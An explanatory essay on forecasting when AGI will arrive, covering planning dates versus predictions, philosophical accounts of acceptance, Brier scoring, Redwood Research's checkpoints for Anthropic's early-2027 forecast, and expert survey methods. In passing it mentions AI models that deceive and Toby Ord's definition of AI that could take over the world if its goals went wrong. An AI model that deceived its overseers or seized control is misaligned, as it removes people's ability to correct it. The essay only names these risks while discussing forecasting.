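# Planning on a fixed forecast date when the timing is uncertain

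## What is a planning date, and how does it differ from a prediction?

A planning date is the date a planner assumes for an event when making decisions, whether or not the planner thinks that date is the most likely. People preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, often use one. They pick a year, say 2028, and arrange their work as if AGI will come then, even if they don't believe it will.

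Suppose the head of a small foundation must decide in October 2026 whether to fund a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The programme needs three years to produce its first useful graduates, so it comes too late if AGI arrives before autumn 2029. She does not know when AGI will arrive. If she plans on 2028, she turns the programme down and spends the money on something quicker. If she plans on 2035, she funds it and has time for a second intake. She might plan on either of these years while expecting AGI to arrive in a third.

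### Reading an arrival distribution

Instead of a single date, she can have an arrival distribution, which gives her probability for each possible date and for AGI never arriving. F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by date t. The percentile date for a probability q is the first date at which F(t) reaches q, so there is a 20% chance that AGI has arrived by the 20th percentile date. The median is the 50th percentile date. The mode is the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive.

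If a forecast allows for AGI never arriving, F(t) need not reach 1. A forecaster who gives "never" a 60% chance therefore has no median date, though she still has a mode and a 20th percentile date. The average date has no finite value if "never" has any probability above zero.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes an unusually detailed probability distribution for when there will be an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduces it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Kokotajlo's mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050.

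The median is later than the mode because the probability curve is lopsided. It rises steeply to its peak and then falls slowly over decades, with 73% of the probability after the peak. So Kokotajlo can, without contradiction, call 2028 the most likely year for AGI and think it probably won't arrive by the end of that year.

The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. Ord adds up the same distribution by American presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, even though the most likely single year falls in the current one, because the next term has four full years and the current one had less than three left when Ord wrote. Percentile dates do not shift in this way, since they depend only on the running total of probability.

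The running total matters to the foundation head because her programme will produce results in the autumn of 2029. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the chance that AGI arrives before then is more than 28%, his probability for the presidential term ending in January 2029, and no more than about 50%, the total he reaches in 2030. She cannot get that range from "2028" or "2030" alone. Ord thinks no single number sums up such a curve. He suggests that a policy maker who understood it would say that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come. Ord admits that this undersells the information in the curve, but he prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean between three and five.

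### Five meanings of "2028"

Much confusion about AI dates comes from people using the same year for different purposes.

A forecast is someone's stated belief about the event. For example, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. Tom's Guide, in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), interprets this as 2028 or 2029. Evidence can directly support or weaken a forecast, and a forecast implies some probability even when the speaker doesn't state one.

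A planning date is a date someone assumes when making a decision. If the foundation head plans on 2028 and AGI comes in 2033, her prediction wasn't false, because she didn't make one. One can still criticise her decisions, but only on whether it was sensible, given what she knew in 2026, to act as if she had two years.

A writer gives a scenario a year in order to describe what the world might be like then. Ord asks his readers to suppose that transformative AI (AI capable enough to change civilisation) arrives in 2028, when the president, leading companies and technology are much the same as today. He then asks them to suppose it arrives in 2035, by which time other companies may lead and China may have caught up on chips. He does not predict either date. AI 2027 was also a scenario, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction.

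OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a target. It expresses an intention about something the company partly controls, and an automated AI researcher is narrower than AGI. A company can sincerely pursue a target that it thinks it has only a modest chance of meeting, so no one can infer a probability from a target.

The last kind is the deadline of a forecasting question, such as "Will an AI system pass this test before 1 January 2029?" The question's writer sets the deadline so that someone can score the answers afterwards. Scoring also requires a definition of passing. Two forecasters can work with the same deadline even if one answers 5% and the other 95%.

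*Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman, 2005) counts believing, assuming and imagining as different ways of regarding a proposition as true. This distinction fits three of the cases well. The forecaster, the planner and the scenario writer can all say "AGI arrives in 2028", but the forecaster believes it, the planner assumes it and the scenario writer imagines it. Listeners tend to hear a statement of belief. According to Ord, most people take a named year as the time when they may start complaining that the event has not happened.

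Speakers also mix predictions with calls to prepare. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His estimate may be sincere, but a listener cannot easily tell how much of the urgency reflects what he believes and how much is meant to make people prepare.

### Planning on a date without believing it

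A person can act on a date of 2028 while thinking it improbable without being confused or acting in bad faith. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account of why in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992). He argues that practical reasoning is guided by what people accept as well as by what they believe. People accept a proposition when they take it for granted in one context, under some practical pressure, though they would reasonably not do so in another context where it matters just as much. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence.

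His main example, which Paglieri quotes at length in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, concerns building costs. Someone about to start a large construction project must choose between doing it all at once and splitting it in two. The carpenter, the plumber and the other contractors can each give only a range of likely costs. Because the builder fears running out of money, he takes for granted that each will charge the top of the range when he works out whether he can afford the whole job. If he were then offered a bet on the actual total, with the prize going to the closest guess, he would name a lower figure, even though his beliefs had not changed.

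The same bet works for dates. Suppose the foundation head bets on a year, and the nearest guess wins a prize. If she bets on 2031 but plans on 2028, then 2028 is her planning date and 2031 is closer to her forecast.

In another of Bratman's examples, a soldier in a war zone assumes something better than he expects, whereas the builder assumed something worse. In the morning the soldier writes a letter in which he doubts that he will survive the day. Then he plans his tour of the battlefield, taking it for granted that he will be there to carry it out. A planning date can likewise be earlier or later than the forecast. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in AI safety while thinking that AGI may well come in four is like the soldier, because she has nothing to plan unless she assumes she will have time to finish. In a third case, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime on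 strong evidence. The man takes his friend's innocence for granted when deciding whom to invite to dinner, but would not do so if he were on the jury.

Paglieri lists five reasons Bratman gives for accepting something one does not believe: to simplify one's reasoning, because one kind of error is worse than the other, to cooperate with others, because of a special relationship with someone, and because some reasoning cannot start without an assumption. All but the special relationship have obvious counterparts in planning for AGI. For example, a single year is easier to work with than a probability distribution, and colleagues who disagree about the probabilities can still plan around the same year.

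Acceptance affects planning before the planner compares options. In the reprint of the essay, Bratman (1999) sets it within his theory of planning by agents who have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Existing plans give a person problems to solve next and limit the options she considers as solutions. Once 2028 is in the foundation's plan, it sets a fixed horizon, the period within which work must produce results. The staff then look for work that will produce results within two years, and the three-year programme may drop off the list before anybody has weighed its merits.

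L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true when one attends to it, and acceptance is a policy of using a proposition as a premise "whether or not one feels it to be true". Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, repeats Cohen's example of an attorney who believes her client is guilty but accepts, for the purposes of the trial, that he is innocent.

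According to Engel, belief is involuntary, responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance is voluntary, aims at success and can change with context. Belief also comes in degrees and acceptance does not, which is the difference that matters most for dates. An arrival distribution expresses degrees of belief about when AGI will arrive. A planner who uses 2028 as a planning date accepts outright, for the decision at hand, that AGI will arrive that year.

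Philosophers dispute whether acceptance is a separate attitude. Paglieri thinks that ordinary beliefs and goals explain every one of these cases. The builder acts cautiously because he believes that costs could reach the top of the range and he very much wants to avoid ruin; saying that he also "accepts" the top figure explains nothing further. This is persuasive for a person deciding alone, and it would make a planning date shorthand for a distribution plus a view about which errors are harmful. But Paglieri does not work through the cooperation cases, where the date can be independent of any one person's distribution. Ten people with ten distributions can write one year into a shared budget and then act on it, even if it matches nobody's belief.

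Engel's own objection is more useful to a planner. He agrees that acceptance differs from belief but denies that it is independent of belief. A man may carry an umbrella on the assumption of rain when clouds are gathering, but if he does so on a clear day when every forecast is dry, his caution begins to look like mania. The builder's top figure also depends on how likely he thinks each cost is. Similarly, a planning date of 2028 is defensible because people like Kokotajlo think there is a real chance that AGI will arrive by then. Someone who thought AGI would almost certainly not arrive before 2050 would need an extraordinary reason to plan on 2028.

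A practical worry remains that people who act on 2028 for long enough will come to believe it. Acceptance differs from belief in that people choose it and confine it to particular decisions, but Soter argues in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that both features take repeated effort to maintain. In her account, a person who accepts something has to keep blocking the usual effects of what she believes and steering her reasoning towards the accepted premise. When she is tired or distracted, she goes back to relying on her actual belief. The effort is small in a narrow context and grows as the context widens.

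Over a long period, the risk is that planning on a date changes what the planner believes about it. Accepting an assumption changes what people attend to and which evidence they gather, so Soter expects that their beliefs may shift unintentionally. She argues by analogy from experiments on people suppressing emotions, which make the mechanism plausible but don't test it on dates. For example, a team that plans on 2028 might follow the news for signs of 2028 and hire people who find the date convincing, and after two years the date might no longer feel like an assumption. Writing down the arrival distribution beside the planning date, with a note of which decisions use that date, would at least help the team notice the drift.

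Acceptance by itself does not settle which date to accept. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston describes the captain of a defensive team in American football who cannot be sure what the other side will do next. The captain accepts that it will make the play that seems most likely and lines up his men accordingly, whereas Bratman's builder accepted the top of the range. Alston adds that a person can also adopt a working assumption, which is weaker than acceptance. Many planning dates are probably only working assumptions.

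### How far apart the forecasts are

The figures below show how much a planner's choice of forecaster matters. Hassabis's comes from Tom's Guide and the rest from Forethought.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (January 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Demis Hassabis (October 2026) | AGI, which the article does not define in his words | 2028 or 2029 |
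| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

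Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. At one extreme, a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI already counts as AGI, which puts the date in the past. But forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, although their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Since then Kokotajlo has moved his estimate later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

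The uncertainty within one person's forecast can exceed the gap between two people's medians. Ord's 80% interval, for example, runs from three years to a hundred. He suspects that many disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One side says that AGI could come within a few years and the other says that ten or twenty is more likely, and both are right on Ord's own distribution.

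Forecasts also change quickly. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, which meant the end of 2030 at the earliest. By May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said 2028 or 2029, both earlier than the range he had given ten months before.

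If the foundation head plans around a year that any of these people forecast, she also has to consider which event they forecast for that year. Erdil's 2045 is his median for the automation of all remote work. AI that could do most of her trainees' future work might arrive well before then, so the programme could come too late even if Erdil is exactly right.

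## Why does a forecast need a date before it can be checked?

Before the foundation head relies on anyone's forecast of AGI, she wants to know how good that person's earlier forecasts were. She can find out only if some of them had a deadline. Four things she might hear at a conference illustrate this.

If someone says "AGI is coming" without giving a date, its absence in 2030, 2050 or 2100 wouldn't show the forecast to be wrong, because the speaker could always answer that it hasn't come yet. Only a proof that AGI is impossible, or the permanent end of AI research, would refute the forecast.

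Another says that "AGI is coming soon". This sounds bolder, but the speaker hasn't said how long "soon" is and can extend it later. The meaning of such words also changes over time. Ord notes that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" expected AGI in ten to twenty years. Today the same forecast counts as long.

Unlike the question "When will AGI arrive?", an answer such as "around 2035" can be wrong, but nobody can measure by how many years until AGI arrives.

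A forecaster might carefully define AGI and give a 27% chance that it will exist by 31 December 2028. Anyone can check this forecast on 1 January 2029, or sooner if AGI arrives sooner. The forecast is resolvable because it has a stated event, a deadline and a test of whether the event has happened. "AGI is coming" and "AGI is coming soon" are open-ended forecasts. They have no deadline, so however long AGI takes, it could still arrive later. With a deadline, the answer is "no" if AGI doesn't exist by then.

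Vagueness can also be useful to the person making the promise. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI's promoters place its benefits in an undefined future, where almost nobody can verify them now, and that this sustains attention and investment. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on public statements by leading figures in AI and doesn't measure how much investment depends on the vagueness. Some AI companies have named dates, and investors and critics can hold them to those dates.

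### Scoring a probability

Suppose someone gives AGI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He thinks it probably won't arrive by then, but neither outcome would prove him wrong. An outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so forecasters score the ones in between.

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 27% scores 0.27², or 0.073, if the event does not happen, and 0.73², or 0.533, if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

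Under this formula, where lower scores are better, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q but states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when she states what she believes. A forecaster who believes 27% and says so expects a score of 0.197. If she says 50% to sound more alarming, she expects 0.25.

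One result is still weak evidence of how well she forecasts. A rival might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the deadline, compared with her 27%. If it does not arrive, the rival scores 0.0025, which is far better than her score, but the result favours him by a factor of only 1.3 because he gave this outcome a 95% chance and she gave it 73%. A reader who had trusted them equally should then favour the rival by about 57 to 43. If AGI does arrive, the factor is 5.4 in her favour, and the same reader should favour her by about 84 to 16.

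If the two forecasters answered many unrelated questions in this way, and 27% was the right probability each time, it would take about 65 questions for the gap between their average scores to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. AGI will arrive at most once, so its arrival can't provide that many unrelated questions.

Scoring "when" forecasts only on events that have already happened can also make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 2031 for each of a hundred AI milestones, and she is right that half of them will happen by then. By the end of 2027, fifteen have happened. If someone scores only those fifteen, her medians all look about four years too late or more. A colleague who answered "2027" to everything looks very accurate, because the score leaves out the 85 milestones he got wrong.

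The remedy is to ask for the probability that each milestone will happen by the end of 2027 and to score all hundred on that date. If she answered 15% each time, her average Brier score is 0.13. If the colleague answered 50% each time, his is 0.25. The scorer can record a "yes" as soon as a milestone happens, but has to wait for the deadline to record a "no" for the rest.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median answers were 2030 from AI experts, 2028 from superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) and 2037 from the public. If a model manages this in 2027, the public's answer will immediately look poor, but confirming that answer would take until 2037, eleven years after the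 report.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for an AI action plan. It wrote on the web page announcing them, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use every digital interface that a human worker uses, and can work on their own for days or weeks at a time.

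This is much better than "soon", but it lacks a probability and an exact deadline. Anthropic also worded it differently in different places. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Nothing that happens in 2027 could refute that, because "could" and "as soon as" allow any later date.

In November 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, collected these variations in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Redwood also quoted the submission's line that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before late January 2029. It read that line as a probability of perhaps 80%, "we expect" as more than 50%, and "could" as perhaps 25%. To make the forecast checkable, it assumed that Anthropic meant about 50% by early 2027.

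Redwood then worked out what powerful AI would be able to do if it fitted Anthropic's description:

- It could do all or nearly all AI research and development, without human help, at least as fast as people do it now.
- In most scientific fields, it could do nearly all the research work that people can do remotely at any given company or laboratory.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

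Redwood took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but, to be generous, extended the deadline to the end of the first half. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Redwood thought AI research would be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait longer, because Anthropic forecast that the systems would exist but did not promise to release them.

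Redwood's probability was about 6%. If the forecast fails, Anthropic's assumed 50% scores 0.25 and Redwood's 6% scores 0.004, but the failure favours Redwood by a factor of only about 1.9. Redwood warned against concluding too much from one miss. If powerful AI arrives on time, the result favours Anthropic by a factor of more than eight.

Anyone who must decide before July 2027 can't wait until then to check the forecast, so Redwood also worked backwards to earlier checkpoints. It took the *AI 2027* scenario, where AI this powerful appears in September 2027, and shortened the remaining steps to about 60% of their original time, so that it appeared in March instead. The speed-up in the table is how much faster a company's research engineers would have to work without AI to match the benefit the company gets from it.

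| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Work that AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not needed | All or nearly all research engineering |
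| February 2027 | Not needed | All or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not needed | Everything in Anthropic's description |

These are Redwood's guesses at what Anthropic's view implied. Anthropic had not published any such steps and might reject some of them. Redwood itself expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like March 2026 in the table.

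By late November 2026 the forecast was still open, with about seven months to go before Redwood's deadline. The evidence on the speed-up points to a slower path than the one in the table. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and later at 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic, below the table's 1.8 for March. These figures are estimates, and people who measure other things get much larger numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered whether AI had become as useful to Anthropic's technical staff as being able to do four hours of work in every hour. Redwood thought this very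 unlikely, but said it would radically shorten its timelines if it were true.

On another measure, Redwood expected progress to be slower than it was. Redwood extended a steady trend found by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, which implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, more than seven months early.

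AI research was still some way from full automation in August 2026. The Korean writer Jason Lee reports Anthropic's internal figures in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Forecast Be Graded?", 2026). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led under 1% of the company's model research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. That is a steep rise, but these are the company's own figures, and the forecast requires AI to lead nearly all of the work.

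In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This isn't conclusive either, because more computing power and staff also speed up development.

Redwood's list is also useful when something spectacular happens, because without it each side could choose the part of Anthropic's description that suited it. In late November, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof stands, people could argue that the Nobel-level part of the description has come true, at least for mathematics, but the proof would not show that AI can do nearly all the remote work in a biology laboratory or an accounts department.

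Anthropic's leaders have also made claims that are harder to check. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes Clark telling an audience at the IMF and World Bank meetings that "the singularity is here". He offered AI's progress on hard scientific problems as evidence, but the article gives no test that would show the singularity had not begun. If July 2027 passes without powerful AI, a supporter could cite this claim and say the important part had already happened.

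### "AGI 2027" and a defined AGI

A forecast needs a clear outcome as well as a date before it can be checked. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review published by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the following year. *The Calls We Got Right*, also from the State of AI Report, describes them as "written to be graded". The edition of 8 October 2026 has nine. One of them, listed in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents. A reader can check that by looking up the card companies' rules. The ninth is only "AGI 2027", which gives a date but doesn't specify what would count as AGI.

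Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would count as a miss. His prediction had already come true when he made it if we use the standard of the *Nature* article that said existing AI is AGI, but it could fail badly under a stricter one. Lee expects that in a year some people will say AGI has arrived and others will say it's far off, with no way to prove either side wrong. The deadline is also unclear, because Benaich grades his predictions each autumn but 2027 doesn't end until December.

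Benaich's grades of his past predictions show why wording matters. In 2025 he predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. AI agents began to buy things, but neither figure was established, so he recorded a miss. He had also predicted that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery". Several groups claimed one, but people disagreed about how significant the discoveries were, and he recorded a partial hit. In 2018 he had predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion, and when he graded that prediction, he noted that it was not entirely clear how to evaluate it.

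The predictions also lack probabilities. Of the 69 that Benaich has graded since 2018, he counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that 48% hit rate is a good record depends on how sure he was of each prediction. Counting partial hits as misses, his average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.52 if he was certain of every prediction and 0.25 if he gave each an even chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI more carefully when it surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked about a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

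Testing every occupation would be a huge undertaking, so the institute had the panel decide. Forecasters gave the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

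Anyone who quotes "2050" from this survey should also quote the 80% chance that the panel comes to agree before 2100, because the year applies only if it does. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not falls some years after 2050. One weakness of the method is that forecasters are predicting what a panel will say, and its membership may have changed completely by then, but the method still gives them a single event to argue about.

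Lee defends the two-word prediction by arguing that it may be more of a declaration than a measurement, and that with no agreed definition of AGI, choosing one largely decides the date. A strict definition pushes the date later and a loose one puts it in the past. That is true, but it is a good reason to publish two dates, each with its own definition. If the definition is left out, readers can supply their own and believe that they agree.

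### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even with a clear definition, the answer depends on how someone asks the question. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, half of the researchers estimated the probability that a milestone would be reached within a fixed number of years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach a fixed level. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a study for the research group AI Impacts, gives the raw median answers for 2023.

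| Milestone | Asked how many years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

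When asked about tasks, researchers who had to name a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while those who had to give probabilities reached 50% only at 40 years. Someone with a complete arrival distribution in mind would give matching answers to both questions, because both answers are points on the same curve. The mismatch suggests that many researchers had no such distribution in mind and put one together while answering.

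The wording of the milestone mattered even more. A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come close, yet the survey's original analysis gave a median of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski looked at seven articles that cited the results, and six gave only the figure for tasks.

To combine the answers, an analyst has to draw a full curve through each person's three points and then merge the curves. Earlier analysts averaged the probabilities for each year, but a few very confident people can raise that average a lot. Adamczewski used the median instead, and he pooled tasks with occupations. The earlier method, applied to tasks alone, gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. His method gave 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, and he advises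 against quoting the 50% year alone.

The early end of the curve is the most worrying part for a planner. The 20th percentile date moved 17 years, from 2031 to 2048, though no researcher's answers had changed. Someone who plans on an early date because "experts give it a 20% chance" may be relying on an analyst's choice of method. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving a chance below 1% for 2048 and another quarter giving one above 60%.

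The foundation head can avoid part of this problem by asking forecasters for the probability that AGI arrives before autumn 2029, the date that matters to her programme. She should also ask each of them by what year the chance reaches, say, 30%. If the two answers conflict, the forecast is less reliable than it looked.

### Is the measurable event the one that matters?

A commenter on Ord's essay could not see how to test whether AI "could take over" the world, which is part of Ord's loose definition of transformative AI. People might argue for years about whether AI had reached that point, as they already do about AGI. The commenter also could not see how to tell people who are permanently unemployable, another of Ord's markers, from people who are merely out of work, and wanted Ord to find measurable milestones.

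Ord agreed that his markers were vague and might not all happen together. But he was trying to find out when people must have finished their work on AI, such as making it safe, and he knew of no crisp definition that would serve that purpose. If he had instead forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, which is much easier to check, he would have needed a second forecast of how that date relates to the one that matters. He would also have had to worry about the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the danger.

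Both are right, because the commenter's milestones let people find out who forecasts well, while Ord's loose event is closer to what a planner needs to know. A planner can use both, provided she still estimates the loose event. The foundation head might take a good forecaster's probability that AI will replace 99% of remote jobs by autumn 2029, then estimate how likely her trainees' work is to lose its value before that point. Nobody will score her estimate, but if she writes it down, her colleagues can argue with it.

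### Short-term questions as stand-ins

The other way to find good forecasters is to test them on questions that resolve within a year, then trust them on the long ones. Epoch AI looked back at how 421 people had done on dated questions about AI progress in 2025. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast for remote jobs appeared earlier, came third. That is a reason to take her judgement of AI seriously, but it can't show that her date for full automation is right. The long questions are still open, so nobody can yet check whether the people who did well on the short questions also did well on the long ones.

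A short-term forecast can also be easy to check but of little use for judging the long-term question. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood judged that this had not happened on time, but also thought the share of code was a poor thing to forecast. By autumn 2025 AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, yet staff said it made them only 20% to 40% faster. Even if Amodei had been exactly right, people would have learned little about how close AI was to doing the whole job.

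METR's measure is better, since longer tasks are closer to real work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time would take people 3.4 hours. The Mythos preview came within twenty minutes of that before the survey closed. The experts had apparently underestimated progress on software tasks, which is some reason to think their 2050 forecast for AGI is too late. It is hard to say how much too late, because their definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation and METR's tasks cover only software.

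Short-term questions work best when someone has said in advance how the answer should change the long-term forecast. For example, Redwood said that if AI was speeding up research engineers about threefold in June 2026 and usually completing tasks of several weeks, it would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. These commitments are similar to signposts, which planners use to decide when to move a date. A missed checkpoint need not push the long-term date back by much, because other evidence may have brought it forward.

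Question writers choose deadlines for the scorer's convenience, however carefully they word the question. They like 31 December because the year ends then, and near dates because they can score them soon. A forecaster who gave AGI a 2% chance by the end of 2026 may earn an excellent score, but that score is no reason to plan on 2026. The foundation head can use the scores to decide whose probability for autumn 2029 to trust. Whether she should then plan on a date before or after it depends on what she would lose by being wrong in each direction, which a Brier score does not measure.

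## Why plan on a near date instead of the whole range?

The foundation head could estimate how each possible grant would do across the whole distribution of arrival dates, then fund the grants with the best average. With unlimited time, she could never do worse this way than by planning on 2028, because she could give the other years less weight whenever that helped. People who plan on a near date reply that teams have limited time and have to work together, or that the near years should get most of the weight anyway.

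Two of their arguments are that a date lets a team work backwards from it and that it lets people cooperate when they disagree about the odds. Both would support planning on 2035 as much as 2028. The arguments for a near date are that the near future is easier to plan for, that work may achieve more if AGI comes soon, and that work aimed at early arrival stays useful if AGI is late. A commenter made all three in a reply to Ord's essay.

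The commenter agrees with Ord that a forecast should cover a wide range of dates, but still thinks most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on early arrival. The commenter puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years (around the end of 2028, counting from 2026) and 50% within five (some time in 2031). The commenter adds that giving more weight to other experts would widen this distribution a little and make its median later, but doubts that this changes the conclusion.

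### Working backwards from a date

Working backward from a deadline requires a single date, which a probability distribution doesn't provide. Suppose the foundation wants AI companies to be using a better test for deceptive AI models by the end of 2028. If companies need six months to adopt a test, researchers must finish it by the middle of 2028. If the research takes a year, it must start by the middle of 2027, and if hiring takes six months, the foundation must approve the grant by the end of 2026. The foundation head now has a task for this quarter and one for each year after it. If she had planned on the end of 2035 instead, she would not have needed to approve the grant until the end of 2033.

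But such schedules leave out delays. Another commenter on Ord's essay described a project that he would expect to take six months, but would estimate at four if he wrote it out step by step, because the steps don't include the things that go wrong. In the foundation's plan, suppose hiring, research and adoption each have an 80% chance of finishing on time and their delays are unrelated. The chance that all three finish on time is then only about 50%. She could start early and leave some slack if the date were distant, but with 2028 she is already at the last possible moment, so any delay makes the test late.

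Working backwards is a good reason to use dates, but she can work backwards from several. If she does this for 2028, 2032 and 2038, she may find that hiring a good research manager comes first on all three lists of steps, and then she can hire one without choosing between the dates.

### Agreeing on a year without agreeing on the odds

One of the foundation's programme officers gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and another gives it 15%. They could argue for months without either producing evidence that convinces the other. Yet both can say what they would want the foundation to have in place if AGI came in 2028, and their answers might well be similar.

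Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* this way. In the discussion of Ord's essay, one co-author explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The others had their own forecasts but found 2027 plausible enough to help with the project. They gave Kokotajlo the final say, which the co-author thought better than designing a scenario by committee. Sharing one date made it easier to cooperate, but it also made it harder to change course. When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, they kept the old date because changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work.

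Agreeing on a date also leaves open how much to spend preparing for it. The officer who says 60% will want to put most of the budget into preparing for 2028, and the officer who says 15% will want to put in much less. If they never discuss the disagreement they set aside, the view of whoever proposed the date will prevail by default.

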